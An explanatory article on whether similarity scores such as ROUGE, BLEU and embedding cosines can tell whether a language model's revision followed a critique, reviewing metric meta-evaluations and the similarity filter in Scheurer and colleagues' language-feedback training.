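# Can automatic similarity scores tell whether a revision followed a critique?

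## Critiques, revisions and how similarity between texts is scored

A language model can revise its own writing. It first writes a *draft*. A person or another model then writes a *critique*, which many papers call feedback, to explain what is wrong with the draft or how to improve it. The first model receives the draft and the critique and writes a new version, the *revision*, which some papers call a refinement.

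Developers can train a model on revisions in the hope that it will then write the better version without needing a critique first. Many revisions are unsuitable for this, because models sometimes ignore the critique, follow only part of it, or fix the fault and add a new one. Developers therefore use a *training filter*, a rule that decides which revisions enter the training data. A common rule is best-of-N selection, in which the model writes N revisions of the same draft and the filter keeps the one with the highest score.

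People can supply that score by reading every revision next to its critique, but it takes much less time and money to calculate how similar each revision is to the critique, either from the words they share or from the vectors that a neural network assigns to them. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) chose revisions this way in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, reasoning that a critique often describes what the improved text would look like. On that premise, the revision that follows the critique best should also resemble it most. The premise holds for only some critiques, as simple arithmetic can show.

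### Similarity, incorporation and quality

*Similarity* to the critique is a relation between two strings of words, and a program can compute it. *Incorporation* is whether the revision makes the change that the critique asked for. *Quality* is how good people judge the revision to be, regardless of the critique. These properties often occur together, so they are easy to confuse, but each can occur alone. If a reviewer wrongly says that a trial took place in 2015 and the writer changes the date to match, the revision incorporates the critique but makes the text worse. A writer who ignores the reviewer and corrects a more serious error elsewhere improves the text without incorporating the critique. A revision can also repeat the critique almost word for word, and so be very similar to it, without making the change it asked for.

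Scheurer and colleagues measured incorporation and quality separately. Their model summarised Reddit posts, and two of the researchers wrote critiques of its drafts. One researcher, who saw the post, the draft, the critique and the revisions, judged how many of the critique's points each revision had incorporated. Two others, who had written none of the critiques, ranked the summaries by quality. They saw the post and the summaries, but not the critique.

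A revision may follow only part of a critique, because a real critique usually makes several points. One critique in the researchers' data concerns a summary of a woman's post about her boyfriend. It asks for the word "committed" to be removed, because the post does not emphasise it. It also asks the summary to add that the boyfriend may have visited an old flame about four months into the relationship, that he denied it when they were both drunk, that he has lied before, and that the woman is torn over whether to raise it again. The revision that the filter chose drops "committed", places the visit "early on", and includes the denial and the earlier lies. It leaves out the four months and most of the woman's dilemma. A yes-or-no verdict on such a revision would be arbitrary, so the researchers counted separately how often a revision took up at least one point, more than one, and all of them.

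The same experiment gives some evidence that a critique does not always lead to a better text. Evaluators ranked five summaries of each post, including the draft, and the researchers converted the ranks into win rates, which measure how often people prefer one method's text to another's, counting ties as half. When the draft ranked fourth, the model's revisions had a win rate of 83% over it with the critique and 49% without. When the draft ranked second, revisions with the critique did worse, at 7.8% compared with 31% without. Some of this is an artefact, because few texts can beat a draft in second place, and the model without a critique often returned the draft word for word, which counted as half a win. Even so, a critique of an already good draft may not make the next version better.

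A revision may also match a critique without being caused by it. Suppose a critique points out a misspelt name, and the revision spells it correctly. The model may have followed the critique, or it might have corrected the name anyway.

Scheurer and colleagues ran the comparison that can separate these cases. They gave the model the post and the draft, but not the critique, and asked for an improved summary. The revisions still incorporated at least one of the critique's points 15% of the time, with a standard error of 3.6 percentage points, so a revision can make a requested change even when the model hasn't seen the request. The rate is probably low because so many of the revisions in this experiment were copies of the draft. A model that rewrote more freely would match more of the critic's points by chance. The figure comes from 100 posts judged by one person.

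A similarity score cannot show whether a critique caused a particular revision. The score depends only on the words of the two texts, so two identical revisions get the same score even if only one was prompted by the critique. Estimating the critique's effect requires comparing many revisions, some made with the critique and some without. If the model happens to make the right change without relying on the critique, the example is just as useful for training it to write good summaries, but less useful for teaching it to act on critiques, because the critique made no difference.

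### Scores from shared words

Researchers developed similarity scores to grade machine translations and summaries without hiring human graders for every experiment, not for use with critiques. *ROUGE* (Lin, 2004) states that even a simple manual evaluation on the scale of the Document Understanding Conference, a large test of summarisation systems, would take more than 3,000 hours. A similarity score compares the machine's text, the *candidate*, with a *reference*, an answer, usually written by a person, that serves as the standard.

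A *lexical score* is a similarity score that a program computes from shared words or word sequences. ROUGE-1 F1 is the simplest in wide use. Count the words that the two texts have in common and call the number m. A word that occurs twice in one text and once in the other counts once. If the candidate has a words and the reference has b, then:

precision P = m / a

recall R = m / b

F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = 2m / (a + b)

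ROUGE-1 F1 scores the word overlap between two texts from 0, if they have no word in common, to 1, if they consist of the same words in any order. Precision alone would favour very short candidates and recall alone very long ones, so F1 takes their harmonic mean, which is high only when both are high. ROUGE-1 is the one-word case of the ROUGE-N family, which Lin originally defined as pure recall; the R in the name stands for "recall". When there are several references, Lin uses the best match.

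Word order does not affect ROUGE-1. In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman", and the candidates are "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police". Each candidate shares three of its four words with the reference, so both get 0.75, although they report opposite events. ROUGE-L, a related score, uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. It gives the first candidate 0.75 and the second 0.5.

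BLEU, the traditional score for machine translation, takes order into account by matching runs of words. An *n-gram* is a run of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, let pₙ be the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference, where each n-gram in the reference can serve for one match only. Then:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if c > r, and BP = exp(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

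Here c is the length of the candidate and r is the length of the reference. The brevity penalty, BP, is needed because the four precisions don't measure recall. Without it, a candidate of four well-chosen words could get a perfect score. The result again lies between 0 and 1, though many papers multiply it by 100. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) explains that with several references, each n-gram is credited up to the highest number of times it appears in any one of them.

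BLEU was meant for whole test sets, and it adds up the matches over all the sentences before dividing. On a single short text, a zero in any of the four precisions makes the whole score zero, so a text that shares no four-word run with the reference scores zero. Sentence-level versions therefore *smooth* the counts, for instance by replacing a zero with a small number. The score depends on the smoothing method and on how the program splits text into words. *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (2018) found that differences of this sort often changed the score by much more than the gains researchers reported for new translation methods, and asked researchers to state their settings. Training filters need the same detail, because a rule such as "keep revisions with a BLEU above 0.3" can select different revisions under different settings.

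BM25 comes from search engines. It adds a weight for each query word that appears in a document, and the weight is larger for words that are rare in the whole collection. The weight also rises with how often the word occurs in the document, corrected for the document's length, but each additional occurrence adds less. In a training filter, the critique would be the query and the revision would be the document, so a match on "asthma" would count for far more than a match on "the".

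### Scores from vectors

Lexical scores give no credit for a synonym. An *embedding score* is meant to do better. An embedding is a vector, a list of numbers, that a neural network assigns to a word or a text, and training places items with related meanings near each other. The usual measure of nearness for two vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

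The cosine of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, built a score that keeps the logic of precision and recall but replaces exact matches with cosines. A network such as BERT assigns a vector to every word, or piece of a word, and the vector depends on the surrounding words, so "bank" near "river" differs from "bank" near "loan". Each word of one text then pairs up with whichever word of the other has the highest cosine with it. If the reference has k words with vectors xᵢ and the candidate has l words with vectors yⱼ:

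recall R = (1/k) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

precision P = (1/l) × Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Several words may pair with the same partner. An optional weighting gives rare words more influence, as in BM25. The paper illustrates the benefit of this pairing with the reference "people like foreign cars". BLEU gives a higher score to "people like visiting places abroad", which repeats two of the reference's words, than to "consumers prefer imported cars", which repeats one and means the same thing.

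BERTScore can range from −1 to 1, but Zhang and colleagues report that actual scores fall within a much narrower range. They therefore offer a rescaled version, which replaces each score s with (s − b) / (1 − b), where b is the average score for a million pairs of random, unrelated sentences. Unrelated texts then score near 0. Rescaling doesn't change the rankings, so a best-of-N filter picks the same revision either way, but a filter with a fixed threshold needs a new one.

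The other approach represents each text as one vector and compares two texts with a single cosine. In *Sentence-BERT*, Reimers and Gurevych (2019) describe the standard method, which runs the text through the network and averages the vectors of all its words (*mean pooling*). The original BERT has to process two sentences together to compare them, and Reimers and Gurevych estimate that it would need about 65 hours to find the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences. With one vector per sentence, the search takes about five seconds. A filter saves time in the same way, because it embeds each critique and each revision only once and the comparisons after that take almost no computation.

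Averaging the vectors of an ordinary BERT works badly, and in Reimers and Gurevych's tests it did worse than averaging vectors from GloVe, an older and simpler kind of word vector. The network needs further training on pairs of sentences, and the kind of similarity it measures depends on those pairs. Reimers and Gurevych used about a million, labeled for whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. None of these labels marks whether a text does what a sentence asks. Scheurer and colleagues used a different embedding network, from OpenAI, but compared vectors in the same way. They computed one vector for the critique and one for each of 20 revisions, then picked the revision with the highest cosine similarity to the critique.

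Learned metrics use a network trained to predict the marks that human graders would give. *BLEURT* (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020) trains its network first on 6.5 million artificial pairs, in which the second sentence is a damaged or reworded copy of the first, and then on human ratings of candidate texts paired with references. *COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020), which scores translations, adds the source sentence as a third input. Both metrics can be run with a critique in place of the reference, but their training gives the resulting score no meaning for a critique paired with a revision.

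### Which texts to compare

Each of these formulas can score any two texts, or any three for COMET. The choice of texts matters at least as much as the choice of formula.

Most of the scores were designed to compare a text, here the revision, with a reference, and researchers still use them this way. Chang and colleagues trained models with BLEU as the reward, computed against reference answers from people or from other language models. *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses BERTScore F1 between a model's line of film dialogue and the known correct line as one of four rewards. Good results from such work do not carry over to critiques, because a reference, unlike a critique, is an example of the wanted text, so similarity to it means having the wanted content, at least roughly. The drawback is that somebody has to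 write the reference, and a developer who had one for every draft could train on the references directly and would have much less need for a filter.

Comparing the revision with the critique is appealing only because it needs no extra text. But a critique describes a change, so it may contain words that belong in the revision, words that should be left out of it, and words such as "remove", "mention" and "unclear" that only comment on the text. None of the formulas above distinguishes these three kinds of words.

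A third option is to compare the critique with only the edit, meaning the words the writer inserted or deleted when revising the draft. The critique and the edit both concern a change, so they are more directly comparable. An unchanged draft has an empty edit and scores zero. This method requires an extra step, because a program has to align the two versions and identify what changed, and somebody has to decide how to count deleted words.

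Finally, one can compare the revision with the draft. This ignores the critique, so it cannot measure incorporation, but it shows how much the writer changed and catches the copies that Scheurer and colleagues found so often. A version used in translation is the human-mediated translation edit rate (HTER), which is the number of edits separating a machine translation from its human-corrected version, in proportion to its length. Rei and colleagues trained one variant of COMET to predict HTER as an estimate of how much work a translation will take to correct. A high edit rate means a lot of work, but it doesn't show whether the changes were the right ones.

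### A removal and an addition

A small example shows how much these comparisons can differ. The draft is "The drug cures asthma and has few side effects", and the critique is "Remove the claim that the drug cures asthma". The three candidates are the correct revision, "The drug has few side effects"; the unchanged draft; and a text that repeats the critique's wording, "The claim that the drug cures asthma was removed". The score is ROUGE-1 F1, computed on lowercase text without *stemming*, which would reduce "removed" to "remove".

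The critique has eight words. The correct revision has six words and shares two with the critique, "the" and "drug", so it scores 2 × 2 / (6 + 8) = 4/14 = 0.29. The unchanged draft has nine words and shares four, "the", "drug", "cures" and "asthma", so it scores 8/17 = 0.47. The parroting text also has nine words and shares seven, so it scores 14/17 = 0.82. With stemming, it would share eight and score 16/17 = 0.94.

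The table shows the other comparisons. In it, the reference is "The drug has few side effects", and the edit counts as one bag of all the words the writer inserted or deleted.

| Candidate | With the critique | With the reference | Edit with the critique | With the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drug has few side effects | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| The drug cures asthma and has few side effects (unchanged) | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
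| The claim that the drug cures asthma was removed | 0.82 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.44 |

Scoring similarity to the reference ranks the revisions as a reader would. Scoring similarity to the critique reverses that order, so a best-of-N filter would keep the parroting text, which has lost the true statement about side effects and still contains the asthma claim. Scoring the edit ranks the correct revision first, but only narrowly.

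BLEU ranks the candidates in the same order when the critique is used as the reference, so the reversal is not specific to ROUGE. The unchanged draft has precisions of 4/9, 3/8, 2/7 and 1/6 and no brevity penalty, so it scores 0.30. The parroting text scores 0.73. The correct revision shares no three-word sequence with the critique, so it scores 0 without smoothing. The reversal happens because a critique that asks for a removal has to name the thing to remove, and a writer who complies deletes words that the revision would otherwise share with the critique. An exact copy of the critique, submitted as the revision, would get the highest possible score.

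A request for an addition has the opposite effect. Suppose the draft is "The drug reduced symptoms" and the critique is "Say that the trial lasted six weeks". The revision "The drug reduced symptoms in a trial that lasted six weeks" has eleven words and shares six of the critique's seven, all but "say", so it scores 12/18 = 0.67. The unchanged draft shares only "the" and scores 2/11 = 0.18. The premise of Scheurer and colleagues is right here, because the critique states what the better text should contain and the score rises when the revision adds those words. Scoring only the edit, which is the seven added words, gives a slightly higher 10/14 = 0.71, against zero for the unchanged draft.

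A filter that uses one fixed threshold for both critiques misjudges some of the texts. At 0.5, it accepts the correct revision about the trial, but it also accepts the parroting text about asthma and rejects the correct revision about asthma. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 lets in the correct asthma revision, but also the draft that still contains the false claim.

Many real critiques ask for both additions and deletions. The one about the boyfriend asks for several additions and one deletion, and it quotes the word to delete, "committed". If two revisions add the same facts and differ only in whether they keep that word, the one that keeps it shares one more word with the critique.

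## How well similarity scores track human judgement

Researchers test an automatic score by running a *meta-evaluation*, which compares the score with human judgements. They collect texts, usually the outputs of several systems on the same inputs, and ask people to rate them. Then they compute the score for each text and measure how closely the scores agree with the ratings. Almost all published meta-evaluations test scores that compare a text with a reference. These studies show how reliable the formulas are at the task they were designed for, which is a useful starting point for judging them at a different task.

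### Measures of agreement

Let sᵢ be the score of text i and hᵢ its human rating, with averages s̄ and h̄. *Pearson's correlation* measures how close the points (sᵢ, hᵢ) lie to a straight line:

r = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(hᵢ − h̄) / √(Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(hᵢ − h̄)²)

*Pearson's correlation*, r, runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. Some papers report its square, R², so an r of 0.5 appears as 0.25. A single extreme text can change r a lot. *Spearman's correlation* applies the same formula to ranks instead of raw values, so only the order of the texts matters.

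*Kendall's τ* counts pairs. Take every pair of texts, and let C be the number of pairs in which the text with the higher score also has the higher rating, and D the number in which it has the lower rating. If there are no ties:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

pairwise accuracy = C / (C + D) = (1 + τ) / 2

Pairwise accuracy is the easiest of these to relate to a filter. Flipping a coin gives 50%, which is a τ of 0. A τ of 0.2 means that the score is higher for the better of two texts 60% of the time, only 10 points above chance.

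### Ranking systems and ranking texts

The result also depends on whether researchers apply these formulas to whole systems or to individual texts. At the *system level*, they average each system's scores and ratings over all inputs and compare the averages. At the *segment level*, they compare the scores and ratings of individual texts, often several outputs for the same input. A segment may be a sentence, a paragraph or a whole answer.

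In the invented example below, systems A, B and C each write one text for each of four inputs. People rate the texts from 1 to 10, and the automatic score runs from 0 to 100.

| Input | Ratings of A, B, C | Scores of A, B, C | Text with the highest score | Its rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7, 5, 3 | 30, 35, 40 | C | 3 |
| 2 | 6, 5, 4 | 40, 35, 45 | C | 4 |
| 3 | 8, 6, 4 | 50, 55, 30 | B | 6 |
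| 4 | 7, 4, 1 | 80, 55, 25 | A | 7 |
| Average | 7, 5, 3 | 50, 45, 35 | | 5 |

The average scores put the three systems in the right order, and their Pearson correlation with the average ratings is 0.98. Someone who only wants to find the best system could rely on this score. However, among texts for the same input, the score orders only 6 of the 12 pairs correctly. A best-of-3 filter that used it would keep texts with an average rating of 5. That is the average of all twelve texts, so picking at random would work equally well. Picking the highest-rated text each time would give an average of 7.

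A fixed threshold does a little better on the same data. Keeping every text that scores 50 or more leaves four texts with an average rating of 6.25, though none belongs to inputs 1 or 2. Best-of-N selection depends on the ranking within each input, but a threshold also requires scores to be comparable across inputs. Pearson's correlation over all twelve texts is therefore more relevant to a threshold, and it is 0.48. Both methods select individual texts, so a good system-level result is weak evidence that either works well.

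System-level figures are usually higher because random errors average out. Suppose each score equals the text's true quality plus a random error with standard deviation σ. The error in the average over n texts then has standard deviation σ/√n, which is a tenth of σ for 100 texts. A filter that chooses among revisions of one draft doesn't benefit from this, because it scores each revision individually. Averaging also doesn't remove an error that always favours the same kind of system.

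### Early tests of BLEU and its relatives

In *Re-evaluating the Role of Bleu in Machine Translation Research* (2006), Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn showed that BLEU can rank translations differently from people. They used a 2005 evaluation of Arabic-to-English translation run by NIST, the US standards agency. Two judges marked each sentence from 1 to 5 for fluency and for adequacy, meaning how much of the reference's meaning it expressed. Of the seven entries, the one that people ranked first came sixth on BLEU. English speakers without access to the Arabic had produced it by choosing among machine translations of phrases and editing the result. The other six entries came from automatic systems of one type, most of them tuned to raise BLEU. R² between BLEU and adequacy was 0.14 across all seven entries and 0.87 without the edited one. For fluency, R² was 0.002 with the edited entry and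 0.742 without it.

The researchers then created a similar mismatch on purpose. They compared Systran, a translation program built on hand-written rules, with a statistical system they had trained on only 1/64 of the available data, so that its BLEU score was just above Systran's. Three judges rated translations of 300 French sentences and gave Systran far better marks than would be expected from its BLEU score.

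This is partly because BLEU does not penalize some variations that readers would reject. One translation in the NIST data has 18 words and punctuation marks, with 10 matching two-word runs. It can be cut into eight blocks without breaking any of those runs, and the blocks can be arranged in 8! = 40,320 orders. None of these reorderings lowers the BLEU score, although most are nonsense. Callison-Burch and colleagues still thought BLEU suitable for tracking small changes to one system and for comparing systems of the same type. The candidates in a best-of-N filter all come from one model, so they meet the same-type condition, but the filter needs reliable scores for single texts rather than for whole systems.

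Studies of single texts outside translation found that similarity scores tracked human judgement poorly. In *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016) asked 25 volunteers to rate replies in conversations from Twitter and an Ubuntu technical support forum. They compared the ratings with BLEU, ROUGE and several embedding scores, each computed against the reply a person had actually sent. The highest Spearman correlation was 0.36 on Twitter and 0.12 on Ubuntu. A conversation can continue in many good ways, so a good reply may not resemble the recorded one.

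*Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (Novikova, Dušek and colleagues, 2017) studied systems that turn structured data about restaurants and hotels into sentences, a narrower task than conversation. No score reached a moderate correlation with people's ratings of single sentences, even though the fixed facts should make good outputs more alike than good replies in a conversation. The scores worked better for system averages and for spotting very poor outputs.

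Reiter (2018) reviewed 284 correlations from 34 papers in *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU*. He concluded that BLEU is suitable for checking progress while developing translation systems, but advised against using it for other kinds of text, for individual texts, or as the evidence for a scientific claim. A filter that computes BLEU between a revised summary and a critique goes against this advice because it scores individual texts that aren't translations. It also treats the critique as a reference text, which it is not.

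How well a similarity score tracks human judgement also depends on which aspect of quality people rate. In *SummEval* (2021), Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues had experts rate summaries that 16 models wrote of 100 news articles. At the system level, ROUGE-1 had a τ of 0.25 with the experts' ratings of coherence and 0.53 with their ratings of factual consistency. This means it ordered about 63% of the system pairs as the experts did for coherence, and 76% for consistency.

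By then, learned metrics matched human ratings of translations better than BLEU did. WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, regularly invites researchers to submit scoring methods and tests them on the same set of human ratings. The 2022 results paper, whose title includes the advice "Stop Using BLEU", reported that BLEU ordered about 71% of system pairs the same way as professional translators' ratings did, compared with 85% for the best learned metric.

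### Results from 2025 and 2026

In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) tested 48 scoring methods on 16 language pairs, with the output of about 20 translation systems for each pair. For most pairs, annotators marked the errors in a translation and then scored it from 0 ("broken") to 100 ("perfect").

At the system level, the organisers used *soft pairwise accuracy*, which compares two levels of certainty that one system beats another, one based on the score and the other on the ratings. It gives full credit when the two are equal and partial credit when they differ somewhat. At the segment level, they used pairwise accuracy among translations of the same source text and counted a tie in both the score and the ratings as agreement.

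The 2026 task used *pairwise difference Pearson* to measure how well scores tracked human ratings of single texts. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025) introduced this statistic, which takes pairs of translations of the same source and correlates the difference in score with the difference in rating. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by the Tencent Hunyuan team on its translation models, reproduces the results for the eight language pairs the organisers prioritised.

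In the table, chrF is a lexical score that matches runs of characters instead of words, and spBLEU is BLEU computed on pieces of words. COMET-22 is a later version of the learned metric COMET. The model judge is GPT-4.1 in 2025 and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 2026, and neither uses a reference.

| Method | 2025, systems | 2025, single texts | 2026, systems | 2026, single texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.543 | – | – |
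| spBLEU | 0.784 | 0.551 | 0.885 | 0.566 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.554 | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| BERTScore | 0.770 | 0.553 | 0.858 | 0.496 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.539 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| Model judge | 0.849 | 0.489 | 0.924 | 0.736 |

In 2025, model judges were best at ranking systems, but on single texts none of them matched chrF or BERTScore. Lavie and colleagues call it surprising that the older scores did so well, and they do not fully explain it. They note that the source texts were longer and harder than in earlier years and that the languages were more varied.

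However, the older scores' lead on single texts was over a weak baseline. The organisers included a network that rates a translation from its wording alone, without the source or the reference, so it has no information about what the text is supposed to mean. It reached 0.494, and BLEU scored only about 0.05 higher despite having a professional translation to compare against.

The order on single texts reversed in 2026, when Gemini 3.6 Flash finished well ahead of every lexical and embedding score. The models had improved, but the languages, references and statistic had also changed, so the table can't show how much of the reversal is due to better judges. The two columns for single texts also use different scales. Pairwise difference Pearson weights large differences more heavily than small ones. In the invented example above, it is about 0.7, although the score gets half the pairs wrong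 and its top choices are no better than random ones. A value of 0.6 for chrF therefore doesn't mean best-of-N selection with chrF would work well.

Small differences in a score can also be meaningless to readers. From the 2025 data, Lavie and colleagues estimate that two systems must differ by about 3 BLEU points (on a 0–100 scale) for an 80% chance that human ratings will differ significantly. A gap of 0.87 points is enough for an 80% chance that the BLEU difference itself is statistically significant. A researcher can therefore be confident that one system has the higher BLEU but have little reason to think people would prefer it.

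A filter might only need to reject very bad texts, not rank all of them. The WMT25 organisers tested how well different methods could reject translations that annotators had scored below 10, many of which were in the wrong language, dialect or script. For each method they chose, in hindsight, the threshold that gave the highest F1, which is the harmonic mean of the share of rejected texts that were bad and the share of bad texts that were rejected. On English to Serbian, BLEU reached 18%, BERTScore 50%, Claude 4 as a model judge 73%, and a second human annotator 86%. On English to Egyptian Arabic, BLEU reached 80%, but a network that was not given the translation reached 76%, because bad translations were so common that rejecting nearly everything worked. A filter's F1 therefore means little unless it is compared with the F1 of a method that ignores the translation.

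Evidence is mixed on how well similarity scores match human judgement of chatbots' long answers. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites several earlier studies for the view that ROUGE and BERTScore correlate poorly with human preferences on such answers. But Chang and colleagues, who trained models with BLEU as the reward, found that BLEU agreed surprisingly well with people's preferences between chat answers.

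Code review is closer to what a critique filter does, because a reviewer's comment is a critique and the changed program is a revision. *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (Khan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 99 papers from 2015 to 2025. Its most relevant finding comes from an earlier survey by Paul and colleagues, and is about writing code rather than revising it. BLEU, ROUGE and CodeBLEU (a version of BLEU for programs) are only weakly related to whether the code is correct. For example, changing one comparison sign can break a program while leaving nearly all its n-grams intact.

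### Why the figures vary

The correlation between a similarity score and human judgement depends on the references, texts and raters used in the experiment. References have a particularly large effect on scores that match words. Song, Cohn and Specia (2013) note that BLEU was designed for large documents with several references, but researchers often apply it to single sentences with one. Each additional reference gives a good text another chance to match, so a translator's choice of "start" over "begin" affects the score less.

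A poor reference lowers a score's agreement with human judgement more than having no reference does. In WMT25, human raters placed the professional reference above every machine translation in some language pairs and in the middle of the field in others. Lavie and colleagues compared each method's system-level agreement in the two groups. With the weaker references, agreement was lower by 0.151 for BLEU, 0.152 for chrF and 0.148 for BERTScore. Several model judges that used no reference did better on those language pairs, by up to 0.201. COMET-22, which also compares the translation with the source text, dropped by only 0.043. The language pairs in the two groups differ in other ways too, so reference quality may not explain the whole change.

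The spread of quality among the texts matters just as much. Suppose again that the score is true quality plus a random error, and that people rate quality perfectly. With standard deviations σ_q for quality and σ_e for the error, the correlation is:

r = σ_q / √(σ_q² + σ_e²)

If σ_q is 2 and σ_e is 1, r is 0.89. If the texts are more alike and σ_q is 0.5, r falls to 0.45, even though the score is just as accurate. Twenty revisions of one draft by one model will usually be much more alike than the output of twenty translation systems. The WMT25 organisers increased this difference by asking for ratings only on the half of the inputs where the systems' translations differed most. That was a sensible use of the annotators' time, but a filter also has to handle inputs where the outputs differ less.

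Results also change when some of the systems were trained on the score being tested. When Lavie and colleagues left out the translation systems that probably had been, COMET-22's system-level agreement rose from 0.709 to 0.770. BLEU's hardly changed, presumably because few developers still tune their systems to it.

Ties complicate segment-level comparisons. People often give two translations the same rating, while a score with many decimals almost never ties. The WMT25 organisers therefore treated small score differences as ties and chose the cut-off that gave each method its highest agreement. This helps when a score is too fine-grained, but nothing can recover a preference from a model judge that gave both translations 85. Such ties may partly explain the model judges' low figures in 2025. Ties matter less for a best-of-N filter because it can keep either of two equally good revisions.

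Finally, people disagree with each other. *Hy-MT3* describes an experiment in which ten annotators who had majored in English rated 651 translations between Chinese and English from 0 to 100, with three translations for each source text. The ten ratings of a translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points. Translation experts then revised these ratings and averaged them to make a standard. The average annotator agreed with the standard on 54.7% of pairs and the best on 61.3%, even though the standard was built partly from their own ratings. On texts like these, an automatic score with a pairwise accuracy of 58% would do better than most of the annotators.

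Averaging over several raters removes much of the noise in individual ratings. When Liu and colleagues split their volunteers into two groups, the groups' average ratings correlated at about 0.95, so disagreement between people cannot explain the low correlations between automatic scores and human ratings in their dialogue study. Interpreting a weak correlation requires knowing how well the raters agree. Scheurer and colleagues had only one person judge whether revisions incorporated the critique, so agreement can't be calculated from their data.

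### Comparing with a critique instead

Much of this applies whatever text the scores use as the standard. A critique filter has to select individual texts, usually from similar candidates, and reference-based scores do worst under those conditions. It also has only one critique to compare with. Adding more critiques would not help the way extra references do, because different critiques may require different changes, while references are all versions of the same wanted text. A filter that took the best match among several critiques, as ROUGE does with references, could give a high score to a revision that followed only one of them.

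Correlations measured for similarity to a reference do not carry over to similarity to a critique. A text that moves towards a reference normally gains in both score and quality, whereas similarity to a critique can rise or fall when the writer complies, as in the trial and asthma examples. A correlation of 0.3 over a mixed set of critiques could mean that the score is weakly useful throughout, or that it works well on additions but is higher for the wrong revision on most removals. Researchers would have to report results separately for each kind of request to distinguish these two cases.

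Most of the studies above also asked people about quality, but a critique filter is supposed to select revisions that incorporate the critique. If fluent revisions happened to share more words with critiques, the score would correlate with quality but still be useless for finding the revisions that followed the critique.

The new part of the WMT (2026) task is closer to what a filter needs. Participants had to decide, yes or no, whether a translation is free of errors, so that people could publish it without checking it. The corresponding test for critiques would take several revisions of each draft, have more than one person judge which of them make the requested change, and count how often the highest-scoring revision is one that does. It would then compare that rate with the rate for a revision chosen at random.

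## Testing similarity to the critique as a way to choose revisions

No published study seems to have run exactly that test, but Scheurer and colleagues came close. They introduced the similarity filter in 2022 with encouraging results. A year later they compared it with picking a revision at random, and people liked the filter's choices no better than the random ones.

### The training method

The filter is one step of a method that the group now calls Imitation learning from Language Feedback (ILF). Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, describe it as a loop:

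1. A language model reads an input c, such as a Reddit post, and writes a draft d, such as a summary of the post.
2. A person writes a critique f of the draft.
3. A model reads c, d and f and writes N revisions, r₁ to r_N.
4. A scoring function R picks the revision r* with the highest score.
5. The developers *fine-tune* the first model, which means training it further, so that it becomes more likely to write r* when it sees c alone.

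The fine-tuned model can then write new drafts, and the loop starts again. In step 5 the model's input includes neither the draft nor the critique, so the critique helps only by improving the text the model learns to imitate.

In the researchers' derivation, each revision should count in training with a weight that depends on its score. If the model was equally likely to write each of the N revisions, the weight is:

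wᵢ = exp(βR(rᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(βR(rⱼ))

The number β sets how much a revision's score affects its weight. At β = 0, all revisions have equal weight. The researchers let β grow without limit, which gives the top-scoring revision a weight of 1 and all the others 0. This keeps the method simple, but a difference of 0.001 in the score can determine which text the model learns from.

The method works with any score R. In 2022 the group used R = cos(E(f), E(r)), where E is the OpenAI embedding network, f is the critique, and r is the revision. This score does not use the post or the draft.

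### The 2022 experiment

Scheurer and colleagues first checked whether language models could follow a critique. They generated sentences with up to ten offensive words and told a model to remove up to three of them and change nothing else. The largest version of GPT-3 produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time, and the next largest 8.7%. Most revisions were wrong even on this simple task, so a filter would have many to reject. The researchers compared each output with the known target sentence, so the check does not show how well similarity to the critique would have identified correct removals.

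In the main experiment, InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, drafted summaries of 100 Reddit posts and wrote 20 revisions of each draft. The group assumed that critiques often describe the ideal text. They made this more likely by telling the critics to mention how to improve the summary.

In one of their examples, the rule works as intended. A woman feels uneasy about spending Mother's Day with her boyfriend's parents. According to the critique, the summary should mention that the relationship is new, that the couple haven't talked about a future together, and that she can't spend the day with her own mother. The selected revision includes the last two facts, in nearly the same words as the critique. A randomly chosen revision leaves out her mother and adds advice that isn't in the critique.

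According to the critique in another example, the summary should mention that a couple have been together for seven months, that the man doesn't want sex, and that the woman is frustrated but thinks she is in love. The selected revision mentions that they are dating and that she is frustrated, but none of the rest. A filter can only choose among the revisions it has, and it's possible that none of the 20 did better.

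The evaluators preferred the selected revisions to the drafts 67.0% of the time, with a standard error of 3.1 percentage points. They preferred revisions chosen at random from the 20 candidates 60.5% of the time, with a standard error of 3.0. Both figures include the benefit of the critique itself, so the filter added 6.5 points. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(3.1² + 3.0²) = 4.3 points, which puts the gain 1.5 standard errors above zero. This is weak evidence for the filter, although the real uncertainty is probably somewhat smaller because the evaluators compared both sets of revisions with the same drafts.

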